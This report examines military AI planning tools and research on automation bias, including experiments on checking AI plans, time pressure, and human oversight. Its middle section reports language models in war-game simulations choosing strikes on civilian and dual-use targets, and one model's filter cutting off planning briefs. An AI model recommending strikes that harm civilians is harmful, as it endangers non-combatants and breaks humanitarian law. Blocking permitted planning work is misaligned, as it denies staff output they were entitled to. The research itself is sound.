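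Whether checking AI plans helps depends on how often the tool's plans are viable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a staff checks 100 AI plans, catches half of the bad ones, wrongly rejects one good plan in twenty, and replaces each rejected plan with its own, which is viable 48% of the time. If 97 of the AI plans are viable, checking lowers the number of viable plans to about 95. If 70 are viable, checking raises it to about 75. If the staff instead repairs the faults it finds and does no harm to the good plans, the totals become 98.5 and 85. A staff that is worse at planning than its tool should therefore repair the tool's plans and be slow to discard them.

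Later experiments have not established the rate. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three AI tools from different companies. One identified what was on the battlefield, another matched forces to it, and a third built the courses of action. A battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* said his team finished five or six taskings in the time that one used to take. Ohlund said the data analysis was ongoing. Errors can accumulate from one tool to the next. If each tool is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right in 91% of cases. If each is right 90% of the time, all three will be right in 73%.

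In another DASH sprint in 2026, the rules of engagement changed during play. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* gives no viability figures for the sprint, but quotes Ohlund as wanting to move towards problems with "no perfect answer". Such problems would be closer to real planning, but would make a viability percentage harder to calculate.

### Which of Donovan's faults have newer models shed?

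In a May 2025 game, the War College's wargamers found that Donovan guessed at arithmetic, handled geography badly and lost track of earlier exchanges. Wilcox and Pfaff, who criticised it for these faults that year, were describing a general-purpose chat system without the right tools attached. Only four months after the game, the purpose-built DASH-3 tools accounted for fuel, timing and routes in under a minute.

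Memory has improved the most. The models in *MA-Bench* read planning packets of ten to twelve documents, up to 243,000 characters long, in a single prompt. A staff no longer has to feed in an order piece by piece and remind the model of the earlier parts. Whether a planning tool can draw on earlier discussions still depends on how its makers store past sessions.

Arithmetic is no longer much of an obstacle either, at least when the model can run code or use a route planner. But an army may not have bought a version with these tools. The brigade at Fort Polk was still getting wrong travel times in April 2026. The tools also help only if the model uses them when a calculation is needed. In *MA-Bench*, models met only 41% of the requirements on forces and resources, the area where Donovan's plan for the staff-course team went wrong.

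There is least evidence of progress in geography. In May 2026, *IFPV* still described general-purpose language models as poorly equipped to perceive weapon ranges, terrain and fire coverage precisely. Col. Bell of the air assault brigade made a similar complaint about three-dimensional space.

*MA-Bench* shows more broadly what recent models miss. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, three of whom work for Donovan's maker, Scale AI, tested twenty models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each model wrote a mission analysis for ten fictional crises, and another model marked the results against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62% of them. Across the main group of sixteen models, briefs contained 58% of the required points that a single document stated outright, but only 33% of those that a planner would have to infer.

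About 60% of the failures were omissions, which a staff is unlikely to catch just by reading the plan. In each brief, the models also made three to five of the listed mistakes, such as treating an uncertain attribution as confirmed. One model, Claude Fable 5.1, had a content filter that cut off every brief in one of the ten crises and most in another.

The 3,000-word limit may have caused some of the omissions, since longer briefs tended to score better when the researchers removed the limit. No human staff took the test, so a real headquarters might score higher or lower than 62%, though the DASH-3 results are a reason not to assume it would score much higher.

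### A viable plan can still be wrong

A plan can be viable and still defeat the purpose of the operation. In one fictional crisis in *MA-Bench*, US forces protect civilians in Cuba while their headquarters prepares, on paper only, for a possible change of regime. The commander's guidance is to keep the two apart, in fact and in appearance, to avoid supporting claims that the United States is planning an invasion. Moving a landing force close to the coast early might be workable, and it would save time if the President later ordered a landing. But it would also make the protective mission look like the start of an invasion, and Cuba or its allies might respond as if it were one. A simulation that scores only the fighting would not account for that risk.

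COA-GPT's score, as Gallitelli describes it, leaves civilians out, so two plans that differed only in how many civilians they killed would get the same score. The score could therefore miss a breach of international humanitarian law, which forbids attacks on civilian targets. An attack on a military target can also be unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive, so somebody has to check plans for both kinds of violation.

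Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured how often language models choose to strike civilian targets and "dual-use" targets, which serve both civilians and the military. He ran 90 simulations of an air conflict between six fictional countries, with the same model playing all six. In each of fourteen turns, every country could take three actions from a list of thirty. The list included five strikes on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets, such as a bridge or a power station.

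| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | About two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | About one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The only statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes was between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5. The models chose dual-use targets far more often than civilian ones, and barely differed in how often they did so. Dual-use strikes may be more troublesome for a staff because their legality depends on the details. An officer will notice a hospital on a target list, but has to investigate which homes and clinics a power station supplies.

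Drinkall also estimated the harm from each strike, using civilian casualties in comparable real attacks. A bridge counted as 5 and a hospital as 210. The models' chosen strikes averaged 16.5 in the early turns and 27.7 in the late ones. If planning tools behave the same way, testing only their first recommendation will understate the harm from strikes they recommend later in a crisis.

These rates should not be applied to the planning tools of late 2026, because all three models are old and were playing governments, not advising a staff. Drinkall also included the hospital among the options, which the designer of a planning tool need not do. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about 1.4% of the time. But given the same scenarios and options, one model picked civilian targets nearly four times as often as another. An army that swaps one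 model for another in its planning software should therefore repeat its legal tests, even if the new model writes better plans.

A plan that is right when the software writes it can also become wrong before anyone acts on it. Suppose the software uses a six-hour-old report to find a good route past an enemy battery. An evaluator with the same data would approve the plan, but if the battery has moved, the column drives into its fire. In the design by Park and colleagues, some enemy positions are guesses from the start, so the staff needs to know which of those guesses the plan depends on.

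Officers who have drafted a plan themselves are more likely to know when it needs to change. Wilcox and Pfaff quote Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and argue that taking people out of key parts of planning reduces its benefits. A staff that accepts a good plan from a machine may save an hour but be slower to see that the planned route no longer works after an enemy battery moves.

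## Why do people accept a plan they could have checked?

The War College team had everything it needed to find the flaw in Donovan's plan, but noticed it only after building on the plan. Psychologists have studied lapses like this since the 1990s, mostly in pilots, doctors and students using much simpler software than today's. Their work and more recent arguments about military AI suggest six causes. These causes often act together, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

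### The first plan narrows the search

People who already have a workable plan have less reason to look for another. They also learn less than if they had drafted one themselves, because each choice in drafting is a chance to notice a problem.

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested three versions of a planning tool on 30 airline pilots, who had to reroute flights around storms. Ten pilots sketched their own routes while the computer worked out fuel and timing. Another ten could also ask the computer for a route that kept within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten saw a route suggested by the computer at the start of each case, but could still sketch or request others. All the pilots had the same weather data.

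In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the software suggested a risky eastern route between two severe thunderstorms because it treated forecasts as certain. Only one of the ten pilots who had to sketch their own routes chose it, compared with three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and four of the ten who got one automatically.

The difference between one pilot and four is small, and a gap at least that large would turn up about 30% of the time even if the tool's design made no difference. The first case gives stronger evidence that suggestions influence what people choose. Nine of the ten pilots in each group given suggestions chose the computer's route, compared with two of the ten who sketched their own. The computer's route was a reasonable choice, but most of the sketching pilots stayed further from the storm. They had to pick the next leg at a point close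 to the storm, which led them to zoom in and wonder whether the forecast might be wrong. Most of the pilots given suggestions looked at the whole route on a national map and saw no problem.

Layton and colleagues think "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. In the third case, nine of the ten pilots who got an automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one direction, a higher number than in either of the other groups. Several rejected the western route because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near its end. They then fell back on the eastern route without asking whether the storms on either side of it might grow. One said afterwards that he actually preferred the western route.

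These pilots looked for alternatives but held them to a stricter standard than the plan they already had. A military staff could likewise reject its own southern attack for lack of engineers, without counting the engineers that the AI's northern attack would need.

Sketching could also lead to a worse route. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm, which took eight minutes longer than going north and burned about 3% more fuel. Three of the four had not looked at the winds. All but one of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions went north. The computer again narrowed the search, but this time towards the better route.

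### A good record lowers vigilance

People have limited attention and tend to direct it where they expect trouble. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that people with several tasks shift their attention away from the one that a machine seems to handle well. Both experts and novices did this, and practice alone did not prevent it. People also caught far fewer failures when a machine's reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

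More errors can get through when a tool becomes more reliable, because staff may check its plans less carefully. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool gets 20 plans in 100 wrong and a wary staff catches 18 of them, so two bad plans get through. A better tool gets only five in 100 wrong, but the staff has relaxed and catches just two, so three get through. Missed errors increase whenever the share that staff miss grows by a larger factor than the tool's error rate shrinks.

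Some of this relaxation is sensible. If a thorough check takes half an hour and always finds the fault, a staff will spend two and a half hours for each fault it finds in the first tool's plans and ten hours for each one in the second's. Whether ten hours is too much depends on how much harm the fault would do, which could be anything from a late supply convoy to a lost battalion.

*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example where deferring to the machine is clearly right. US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Their manual tells them to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. The comparison with planning is limited because catapult launches are all much alike, so past success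 is good evidence that the next one will go well. Ten good plans for road marches are much weaker evidence that a tool can plan a river crossing.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how an automated aid affects vigilance. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that told them when to respond. At six points, the aid gave no prompt when a response was due. On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of these six events, while students without it missed 0.2.

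At six other points, the aid gave a false instruction. The students followed it 3.9 times on average, even though the experimenters had told them that the aid could be wrong and the gauges were always right. Across all 100 events, the students with the aid still made more correct responses than those without it, 88.7 against 83.7.

The students underrated the aid, guessing that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. A student who believed this and remembered that the gauges were perfect should have followed the gauges whenever they disagreed with the aid. So people can stop checking a tool without overrating it. However, the experiment only compared having an aid with having none, and did not compare an aid with a good record to one with a poor record.

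The order in which an AI succeeds and fails seems to matter too. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, cite an experiment in which people judged whether a kitchen's rules were being followed. Those who first saw the AI make a correct suggestion relied on it more afterwards than those who first saw it make a mistake. A military staff might likewise become less vigilant if a planning tool's first plan is good.

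*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) describes automation bias as a habit of compliance that wears away a commander's judgement. It states that people in high-stakes work accept 60% to 80% of wrong recommendations. Skitka's students were in that range, at about 65%, but the West Point cadets who classified aircraft followed wrong AI advice in only about 8% of cases. These rates are too far apart for a single range to describe how people behave in general. The students also made their errors within one session, so years of dependence can't explain them.

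### Plans are hard to verify

Checking a travel time takes one calculation, but checking a plan is harder because parts that work on their own can conflict with each other. An artillery battery may be able to support either the river crossing or the flank attack at six in the morning, but not both. A plan with ten tasks has 45 pairs of tasks that might conflict, and a plan with twenty has 190. Most pairs won't conflict, but the staff doesn't know in advance which ones will.

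One of the sketching pilots in the flight-planning study ran into this problem even though the computer had not suggested a route to him. He picked his route one leg at a time and chose the first turn because it led away from the nearest storm. This brought him to the same poor eastern route that the software suggested to other pilots. He never compared the whole route with a western one, although he said afterwards that the western route was clearly better.

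Lyell and Coiera's review, *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), found automation bias even when people had only one task, usually a diagnosis that was hard to verify. This went against the common view, shared by Parasuraman and Manzey, that the bias comes from doing several tasks at once. If Lyell and Coiera are right, freeing a planner from other duties won't be enough to prevent the bias when the plan is hard to check. They also warn that few of the studies tested whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group.

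An experiment from the same year weakens the case. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that people missed dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no alert, and acted on wrong alerts. But neither interruptions nor task complexity affected how often they made these errors. The two findings may be compatible, since a complex task can still be easy to check. A doctor with a long list of drugs can look up many of the risks one at a time, whereas an officer can't judge the artillery plan without knowing when the crossing will happen.

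When decisions depend on one another, it is also hard to learn from a plan that has failed. Parakh and Feigh had 26 video game players command a naval battle with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Each minute, for up to seven minutes, the players divided five aircraft between attack and defence. They saw a running score, but the result of each decision took time to appear and depended on their other decisions.

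Players scored best when they sent their defenders late and a few at a time, but the defensive adviser recommended sending them immediately and together. After a bad game, players knew that something had gone wrong, but they often kept the same faulty pattern of defence and delayed their attack in the next game instead.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, which is plausible, but they inferred it from changes in play, and some players may just have become more cautious after losing. The advisers, which were not language models, had learned by trial and error and recommended only numbers of aircraft. A language model can explain how the parts of its plan fit together, which might make the plan easier to check or merely more convincing.

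### Fluent text reads as competence

Before language models, a polished order was some evidence of careful work. A staff officer who had taken the trouble to format the unit names and control measures correctly had probably checked the timings too. Software can produce a polished order with no extra effort, so polish is no longer evidence that the timings are right, as the wrong travel times at Fort Polk showed.

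Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that people treat confident and precise AI output as if it came from an authority, even though it is a statistical prediction. He adds that they are more likely to take such shortcuts when they are tired or have too much information.

Experiments with language models support part of this. In 2025, Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people overestimated how often a model's answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer, even when the answer was no more likely to be right. But the participants were judging answers to test questions, not plans in their own field.

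Professional knowledge does not seem to fully protect people from automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice swayed physicians' diagnoses. This suggests that automation bias is not limited to older systems such as cockpit alarms. But wrong advice could sway a physician because it is fluent, because its source has a good reputation or because it comes first. To isolate the effect of fluency, an experimenter would have to give some physicians a wrong diagnosis in polished prose and others the same diagnosis in rough notes.

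Fluent text doesn't always persuade readers. The staff college officers who kept overriding a model's rulings knew the plans under review because they had written them. Fluency probably matters most when readers lack this kind of knowledge and have little else to judge by.

Planners may also misread an AI's stated confidence. In Parakh and Feigh's game, half the players saw a confidence score beside each recommendation. The score came from the probability that the AI's learned policy assigned to its chosen action, which is different from the probability that the action would work. A poorly trained policy can assign a high probability to a bad move. The researchers pooled the results from both groups of players, so the study doesn't show whether seeing the scores made players more likely to follow the recommendations.

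When a language model writes "high confidence" beside a plan, a staff can turn that phrase into a probability only if somebody has counted how often the model's plans work when it uses those words.

### Responsibility spreads

Several people handle a plan before anyone carries it out. The planner may expect the commander to catch any serious fault, while the commander assumes that the staff has checked the details. AI adds what looks like another check. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) calls "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre. Someone who says it may be treating the plan as reviewed because the software produced it.

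Hay adds that a commander may follow the AI to avoid blame. If he trusts his own judgement and gets it wrong, he may look reckless, but if he followed the AI, he can say that he used the most advanced tool available. If courts and promotion boards accept this excuse, following the AI is safer for his career even when he suspects that the plan is worse. He may be doing this deliberately, so it isn't bias in the usual sense. In an army that punished officers for following bad software, the same motive would discourage him from accepting the AI's plan.

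Skitka's experiment offers some support for the idea that people hand over responsibility. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of omission (a correlation of 0.44) and commission (around 0.6). But they answered the questionnaire after the task. Some may have relied on the aid because they felt less responsible, while others may have noticed how much they had relied on it and answered accordingly.

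Experiments that tried to make people feel responsible have had little success. Mosier, Skitka and Heers found in the 1990s that holding airline pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance in a simulator. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the experiment had held them accountable. But the researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, and it may mean only that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check more.

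A more recent experiment on hiring also found that making people responsible for a decision had little effect on how much they checked. In *Check the box!* (2023), participants used an AI system to help select staff. Those made responsible for the decision spent an average of 55 seconds in one of the system's detailed views and made 14.5 clicks there, while the control group spent 48 seconds and made 12.5 clicks. Both differences are small relative to the variation between individuals. Participants told about system errors averaged 74 seconds and 22 clicks, so the measures could evidently detect a larger change.

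None of these experiments recreated a commander's position, because students risked nothing by missing a gauge in a laboratory and pilots could not be hurt in a simulator crash. Real consequences might make an officer check the AI's plan much more carefully, or they might make it much more tempting to follow the AI and use that as an excuse if the plan fails.

### Groups may not help

Skitka used the same joystick task to test whether a second person would catch some of what the first one missed, comparing 48 students who worked alone with 48 crews of two. One member of each crew flew and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while working through multiplication problems.

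On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six events for which the aid gave no prompt and followed 3.25 of its six false instructions. Working in a crew rather than alone made no significant difference to either figure. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in a journal article on crews and solo performers.

A student who misses 1.85 events in six misses about 31% of them. If two such students watched independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so the crew would miss about 0.6 events in six. An experiment of this size would very probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could easily have missed an improvement half that size. The partners must therefore have tended to miss the same events, or else one partner noticed events and failed to get the other to act.

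The multiplication problems may explain part of the result, since they made the second student look away from the screen. An officer whose only job was to find faults in the plan might do better. But officers in a busy headquarters may be similarly distracted.

Automation may also reduce the conversation that makes a group useful. Hay describes NASA experiments in which flight crews using electronic checklists with automated cues followed wrong cues more often, and talked less before making decisions, than crews using paper checklists. He also cites more recent work with generative AI in which people's solutions became more polished but more alike. If four officers each ask the same model for a plan, the staff may get four versions of one idea and mistake their similarity for agreement.

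Groups may still be useful despite these results. The War College team was slow to act on the flaw in its plan, but it did find the flaw, and a lone planner might never have done so.

A planning staff may misremember what it checked. Some of the pilots Mosier and colleagues studied remembered seeing warning signs that they had expected but that never appeared. Similarly, an officer could sincerely remember checking a fuel figure that nobody had looked at.

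### When the alternatives never appear

All six causes assume that people could have found the fault or a better plan. Talbert describes a different failure, in which the software has removed the better option before anyone sees it. He calls this the "triage trap" and insists that it is not automation bias. In his example, a commander with automation bias sees several targets and picks the wrong one because the system recommends it. In the triage trap, the system shows only one target, so the commander can approve or reject it but cannot compare it with others.

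The same thing could happen in planning. Suppose the software generates 40 plans and displays the three with the highest scores. The score rewards destroying enemy units, so a plan to bypass them comes fifteenth. The staff checks the three plans carefully and finds nothing wrong with them. Being more sceptical of those three wouldn't reveal the fifteenth to the staff, but changing what the software displays could. This is why Talbert would treat automation bias by teaching people when to doubt the machine, and the triage trap by having doctrine specify when a system must display competing options or its own uncertainty.

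The boundary is less clear than he suggests. He defines automation bias as giving the wrong weight to options that people can see, but the older definition also includes errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't prompt them. One of his examples fits that definition. In a training exercise, an AI system watching a hotel's cameras gave low priority to a feed that showed a man leaving by a side exit in a simple disguise. The feed was still available to anyone who looked, and after another sensor suggested the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his walk.

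The practical difference is whether a careful person could have found the missing option with the material at hand. A planning staff usually can, since it knows the mission, has a map and can sketch its own bypass. An analyst who depends on software to pick out buildings from thousands of hours of imagery has much less chance. The pure form of the trap is therefore probably more common in targeting than in planning. Talbert supports his argument with examples and doesn't measure how often either failure occurs.

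Displaying more options might not solve the problem. Layton and colleagues suggested that their software could show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to compare them. But they warned that pilots might then fixate on the computer's routes and overlook a better one.

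## What do time pressure and complexity add?

Checking a plan takes time, and delays in war can also get people killed. If an AI's plan is probably sound and the enemy is already moving, a staff may be right to accept it unread. Time pressure makes each minute of checking riskier, and complexity makes checks longer and less likely to find a fault. Either can lead people to follow a machine without checking it. In some experiments, though, people under pressure ignored the machine.

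### When is a check worth the time?

A staff should check a plan when the loss it can expect to prevent is greater than the cost of the delay:

p × d × L > c × t

In this inequality, p is the chance that the plan is flawed, d is the chance that a check would find the flaw, and L is the loss if the staff uses the flawed plan. The loss from each minute of delay is c, and the check takes t minutes. L and c must be in the same units, which could be expected casualties or points.

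Suppose a plan has a 30% chance of a serious flaw that would lose the staff 100 points. A ten-minute check would find the flaw 80% of the time, so it prevents an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.8 × 100 = 24 points. If each minute of delay loses 2 points, the check loses 20 and the staff should do it. At 3 points a minute, it loses 30, so they should accept the plan unchecked despite the 30% chance that it is flawed.

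Deference is biased when the staff gets one of these numbers wrong in the machine's favour. If delay loses 2 points a minute, the check is worth doing whenever p is above 25%. A staff that wrongly puts p at 20%, perhaps because last week's plans were good, will expect the check to save only 16 points and will skip it. Imagining a deadline has the same effect. If the attack can't start before dawn, ten minutes of checking at midnight may lose almost no points, but a staff that feels rushed will act as if it were losing points every minute.

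The inequality assumes that repairs take no time. If fixing the flaw takes another 20 minutes, at 2 points a minute, finding it saves only 60 of the 100 points. The expected benefit of the ten-minute check then falls to 14.4 points, less than the 20 lost by making it. Checks are therefore more valuable while the plan is still rough and easy to change.

A staff can also check only part of a plan. If checking just the fuel figures takes two minutes and would catch 30% of serious flaws, it prevents an expected loss of 9 points, while the two minutes lose 6 points at 3 points a minute. So a staff too pressed for the ten-minute check should still do the two-minute one.

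Complexity can make a full check not worth doing even when the deadline stays the same. At 20 seconds a pair, checking every pair of tasks for conflicts takes 15 minutes for a plan with ten tasks and 63 minutes for one with twenty. If each minute of checking loses 1 point, checking the smaller plan loses 15 points and is worth doing for the same benefit of 24. Checking the larger plan loses 63 points, and the benefit is only 48 even if that plan is twice as likely to be flawed. The staff would do better to check only the pairs of tasks that need the same scarce resource, such as a bridge or an artillery battery.

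### Who sets the deadline?

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) call a time shortage inherent when the deadline comes from the enemy and induced when it comes from a staff's own superiors.

Amoroso and colleagues' example of an inherent shortage of time is nuclear early warning, since a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact. AI might detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to decide. But a false alarm could start a nuclear war, so somebody has to verify the warning, and they argue that this could use up all the time the AI saved. Planning has a milder version of the problem. In the DASH-3 experiment, AI built a course of action about 18 minutes faster than people did, so a staff that spends longer than that checking the AI's plan saves no time, though it may still end up with a better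 plan.

The example of an induced shortage of time comes from press reports about Israeli targeting in Gaza. Anonymous sources told +972 Magazine and Local Call that software had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that superiors judged the targeting staff by how many they produced. If these accounts are accurate, superiors judged a reviewer less favorably for taking longer over a target, even when the delay did not harm the operation, so c was higher for the reviewer than for the army.

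A headquarters can create time pressure unintentionally. *AI for Military Decision Making*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns organisations against hasty or under-resourced decisions based on "a false perception of AI capabilities". For example, a commander who hears that software drafts a plan in seconds might cut planning time from an hour to ten minutes, leaving the staff short of time even though the situation is no more urgent.

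### More plans than anyone can check

Software can also create time pressure by producing many plans. Two tools in the DASH-2 experiment each generated more than 6,000 options for about 20 problems in an hour. One person would need 500 hours to check 6,000 options at five minutes each.

A sensible staff would instead check only the top option for each problem, but 20 checks still take 100 minutes, and the staff has 60. Two people could finish in 50 minutes if they had no other work, but they would not learn whether a better option was ranked lower.

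One person working alone could check 12 of the plans properly, at five minutes each, and accept the other eight unread, or spend three minutes on each of the 20. Which is better depends on how much a hurried check misses. If six of the 20 plans are flawed, five-minute checks on 12 chosen at random will find about 2.9 of the flaws, assuming they catch 80% of the flaws in the plans checked. Three-minute checks on all 20 will find 3.6 if they catch 60%, but only 2.4 if they catch 40%. If the staff check only 12, they should choose which plans to leave unread by where a flaw would do the least harm, not at random or simply because those plans arrived last.

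### Does time pressure make people follow bad advice?

The clearest evidence that time pressure adds to automation bias comes from a game about prescribing medicine to sick aliens. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave online participants a list of symptoms and a set of rules for choosing the best medicine. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the second of two experiments, 316 people played for 20 minutes. Some had on-screen timers, including one that showed a recommended 60 seconds per alien. The best medicine scored 1 and a correct but inferior one scored 0.5.

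| | No timers | Timers |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the AI's wrong or inferior advice, seeing it first | 41% | 59% |
| Matched it, seeing it after giving their own answer | 36% | 44% |
| Average score, seeing advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Average score, no AI | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Seconds per alien, seeing advice first | 76 | 41 |
| Seconds per alien, no AI | 86 | 44 |

Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first followed more bad advice but lost much less accuracy than people working without AI. The instructions encouraged them to treat as many aliens as possible, so speed mattered too. They scored about 1.1 points a minute with timers, compared with 0.6 without them. Relying on the AI was a good strategy in this game because treating one alien badly lost them few points and another was always waiting, whereas a brigade with one river to cross can't make up for a bad plan by producing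 more plans.

Some of the bad advice was also partly correct, because the inferior medicine it recommended still treated the alien. A participant could quickly confirm that the medicine worked without finding out whether a better one existed. Planners do something similar when they confirm that a route is passable and stop looking for a faster one.

The first experiment gave a weaker result. Its 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When they saw the advice first, the share of bad advice they matched rose only from 51% without a timer to 56% with one, which was not statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that once people had worked against a timer, they stayed fast after it disappeared, which may have hidden part of the effect. Participants may have been responding to an imagined deadline, though they could simply have got quicker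 with practice. A staff that has only trained on one-hour problems might hurry in the same way when it has a day.

The task's difficulty mattered as well. In an exploratory analysis, Swaroop and colleagues looked separately at the half of participants who followed bad advice most. On hard puzzles under time pressure, this group scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when it came after they had given their own answer. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference. This fits the idea that an early recommendation does the most harm when a problem is hard and time is short.

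Experiments with tasks closer to military work have mostly had similar results. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024), Tatasciore and Loft had people assign uninhabited vehicles to missions by accepting or rejecting a machine's advice. People used the advice less accurately when they had 12 seconds than when they had 25. Showing them more of the machine's reasoning helped but did not cancel the effect of the shorter deadline, presumably because reading the reasoning also takes time.

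*Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009) found that people looking for targets in simulated drone images depended more on an automated aid when rushed. Their results improved if the aid was highly reliable and got worse if it wasn't. This is what the inequality predicts, since checking matters less when p is low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the 28 participants' average reliance on AI advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure. That measure counts movement towards good advice as well as bad, so the increase was not necessarily bias.

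Rushed people may be right to use a poor tool. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites earlier research suggesting that an aid that is right less than 70% to 75% of the time can be worse than no aid. Swaroop and colleagues' AI gave the best answer only 60% of the time, and people who followed its advice blindly would have scored 0.70. Yet under time pressure, people who saw its advice first scored 0.74, compared with 0.51 for people without it. How accurate an aid must be to help must therefore depend on how well people would do alone in the time they have. A staff with ten minutes to plan could sensibly use a tool that it would ignore if it had two days.

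Two older military simulations show how bad recommendations affect fast decisions, but not what a shorter deadline adds. In 2007, Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Raja Parasuraman had 18 people make "sensor-to-shooter" decisions, choosing which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Some versions of the software organised the information, while others recommended a choice. The software was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When the more reliable software was wrong, recommendations reduced accuracy more than organised information did. With the less reliable software, both kinds of help reduced accuracy when they were wrong. In a simulation Mary Cummings described in 2004, operators redirected missiles already in flight. A computer's recommendation made them faster, but they chose worse when it was wrong.

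Results like these don't show whether people failed to check or checked and missed the error. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias in Computer-Assisted Decision Making*, a genetic study with a similar targeting task, recorded whether participants opened a window that let them verify the information. Recording this under short and long deadlines would show whether time pressure makes people check less often or miss more errors when they do check.

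In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), 36 Belgian cadets and officers did not follow the general pattern. Acting as drone operators, they had either 15 seconds or 4 to decide whether to attack, and worked both with and without AI advice. The researchers report that only the type of scenario had a significant effect on attacks. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't and 60% of the moral dilemmas.

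Participants felt less responsible with AI advice, rating their responsibility at 69 instead of 75 on a scale from −100 to 100. The shorter deadline lowered the rating from 73 to 71. Both differences are small, and participants who felt less responsible did not measurably change how often they attacked.

*Split-Second Decisions* used a similar drone task with military cadets and officers, and included some obviously wrong recommendations. Participants were more likely to make the wrong decision when the AI recommended it, but time pressure did not increase the effect. That may be because the errors were obvious. If a person can see at a glance that a recommendation would kill civilians for no military gain, checking it takes almost no time (t is close to zero), so a shorter deadline barely makes checking harder. A fuel shortage hidden in a twenty-task plan takes longer to find, so these results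 are weak evidence that time pressure is harmless in planning.

Given the Belgian results and Swaroop and colleagues' first experiment, the evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools is weaker than *Offloading Score* (2026) claims. The paper calls it "robust" and uses it to validate a new measure of reliance, which should be higher for programmers who have one hour than for those who have four. The evidence also comes mostly from individuals making decisions in seconds or minutes, as in the timed aircraft task that Kahn and colleagues gave West Point cadets. A planning staff has more time, and its members can divide up the checking.

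### An assistant that got in the way

Overloaded people may also stop using a machine. The novices Price and colleagues tested made little use of their AI assistant. In the busier version of the task, they investigated fewer threats with it than without it.

Eye-tracking showed that participants spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, mostly to read its text. In the busy version, they watched the map for 312 seconds with the assistant, down from 386 without it. They still resolved about the same share of threats, 41% with the assistant and 42% without it. The assistant also seemed to make the quiet version feel more hurried, raising the average rating of time pressure from 31 to 53 out of 100, although that comparison was not significant on its own.

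Participants also trusted the assistant less in the busy version, perhaps with good reason. It had no data on where friendly units were, so it couldn't identify the one closest to a threat. This matters little when threats arrive one at a time, but a lot when several are active and the player has to decide which unit to send where. A new suggestion could also take about ten seconds to arrive, by which time the player might already have acted. The researchers judged most of the suggestions credible but did not score their accuracy, so it isn't clear whether participants ignored good advice or correctly noticed that it had become less useful.

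### When overload leads to deference and when to neglect

Neglect means leaving advice unused because using it would take too much time or attention. It differs from algorithm aversion because the person may never have judged the advice.

Both deference and neglect appeared in an experiment on planning missile strikes. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues gave 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, five minutes to match Tomahawk missiles to missions. They could do this by hand or ask the software for a complete solution, which always met the basic requirements but usually wasn't the best possible. In one of the two scenarios, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan the strike.

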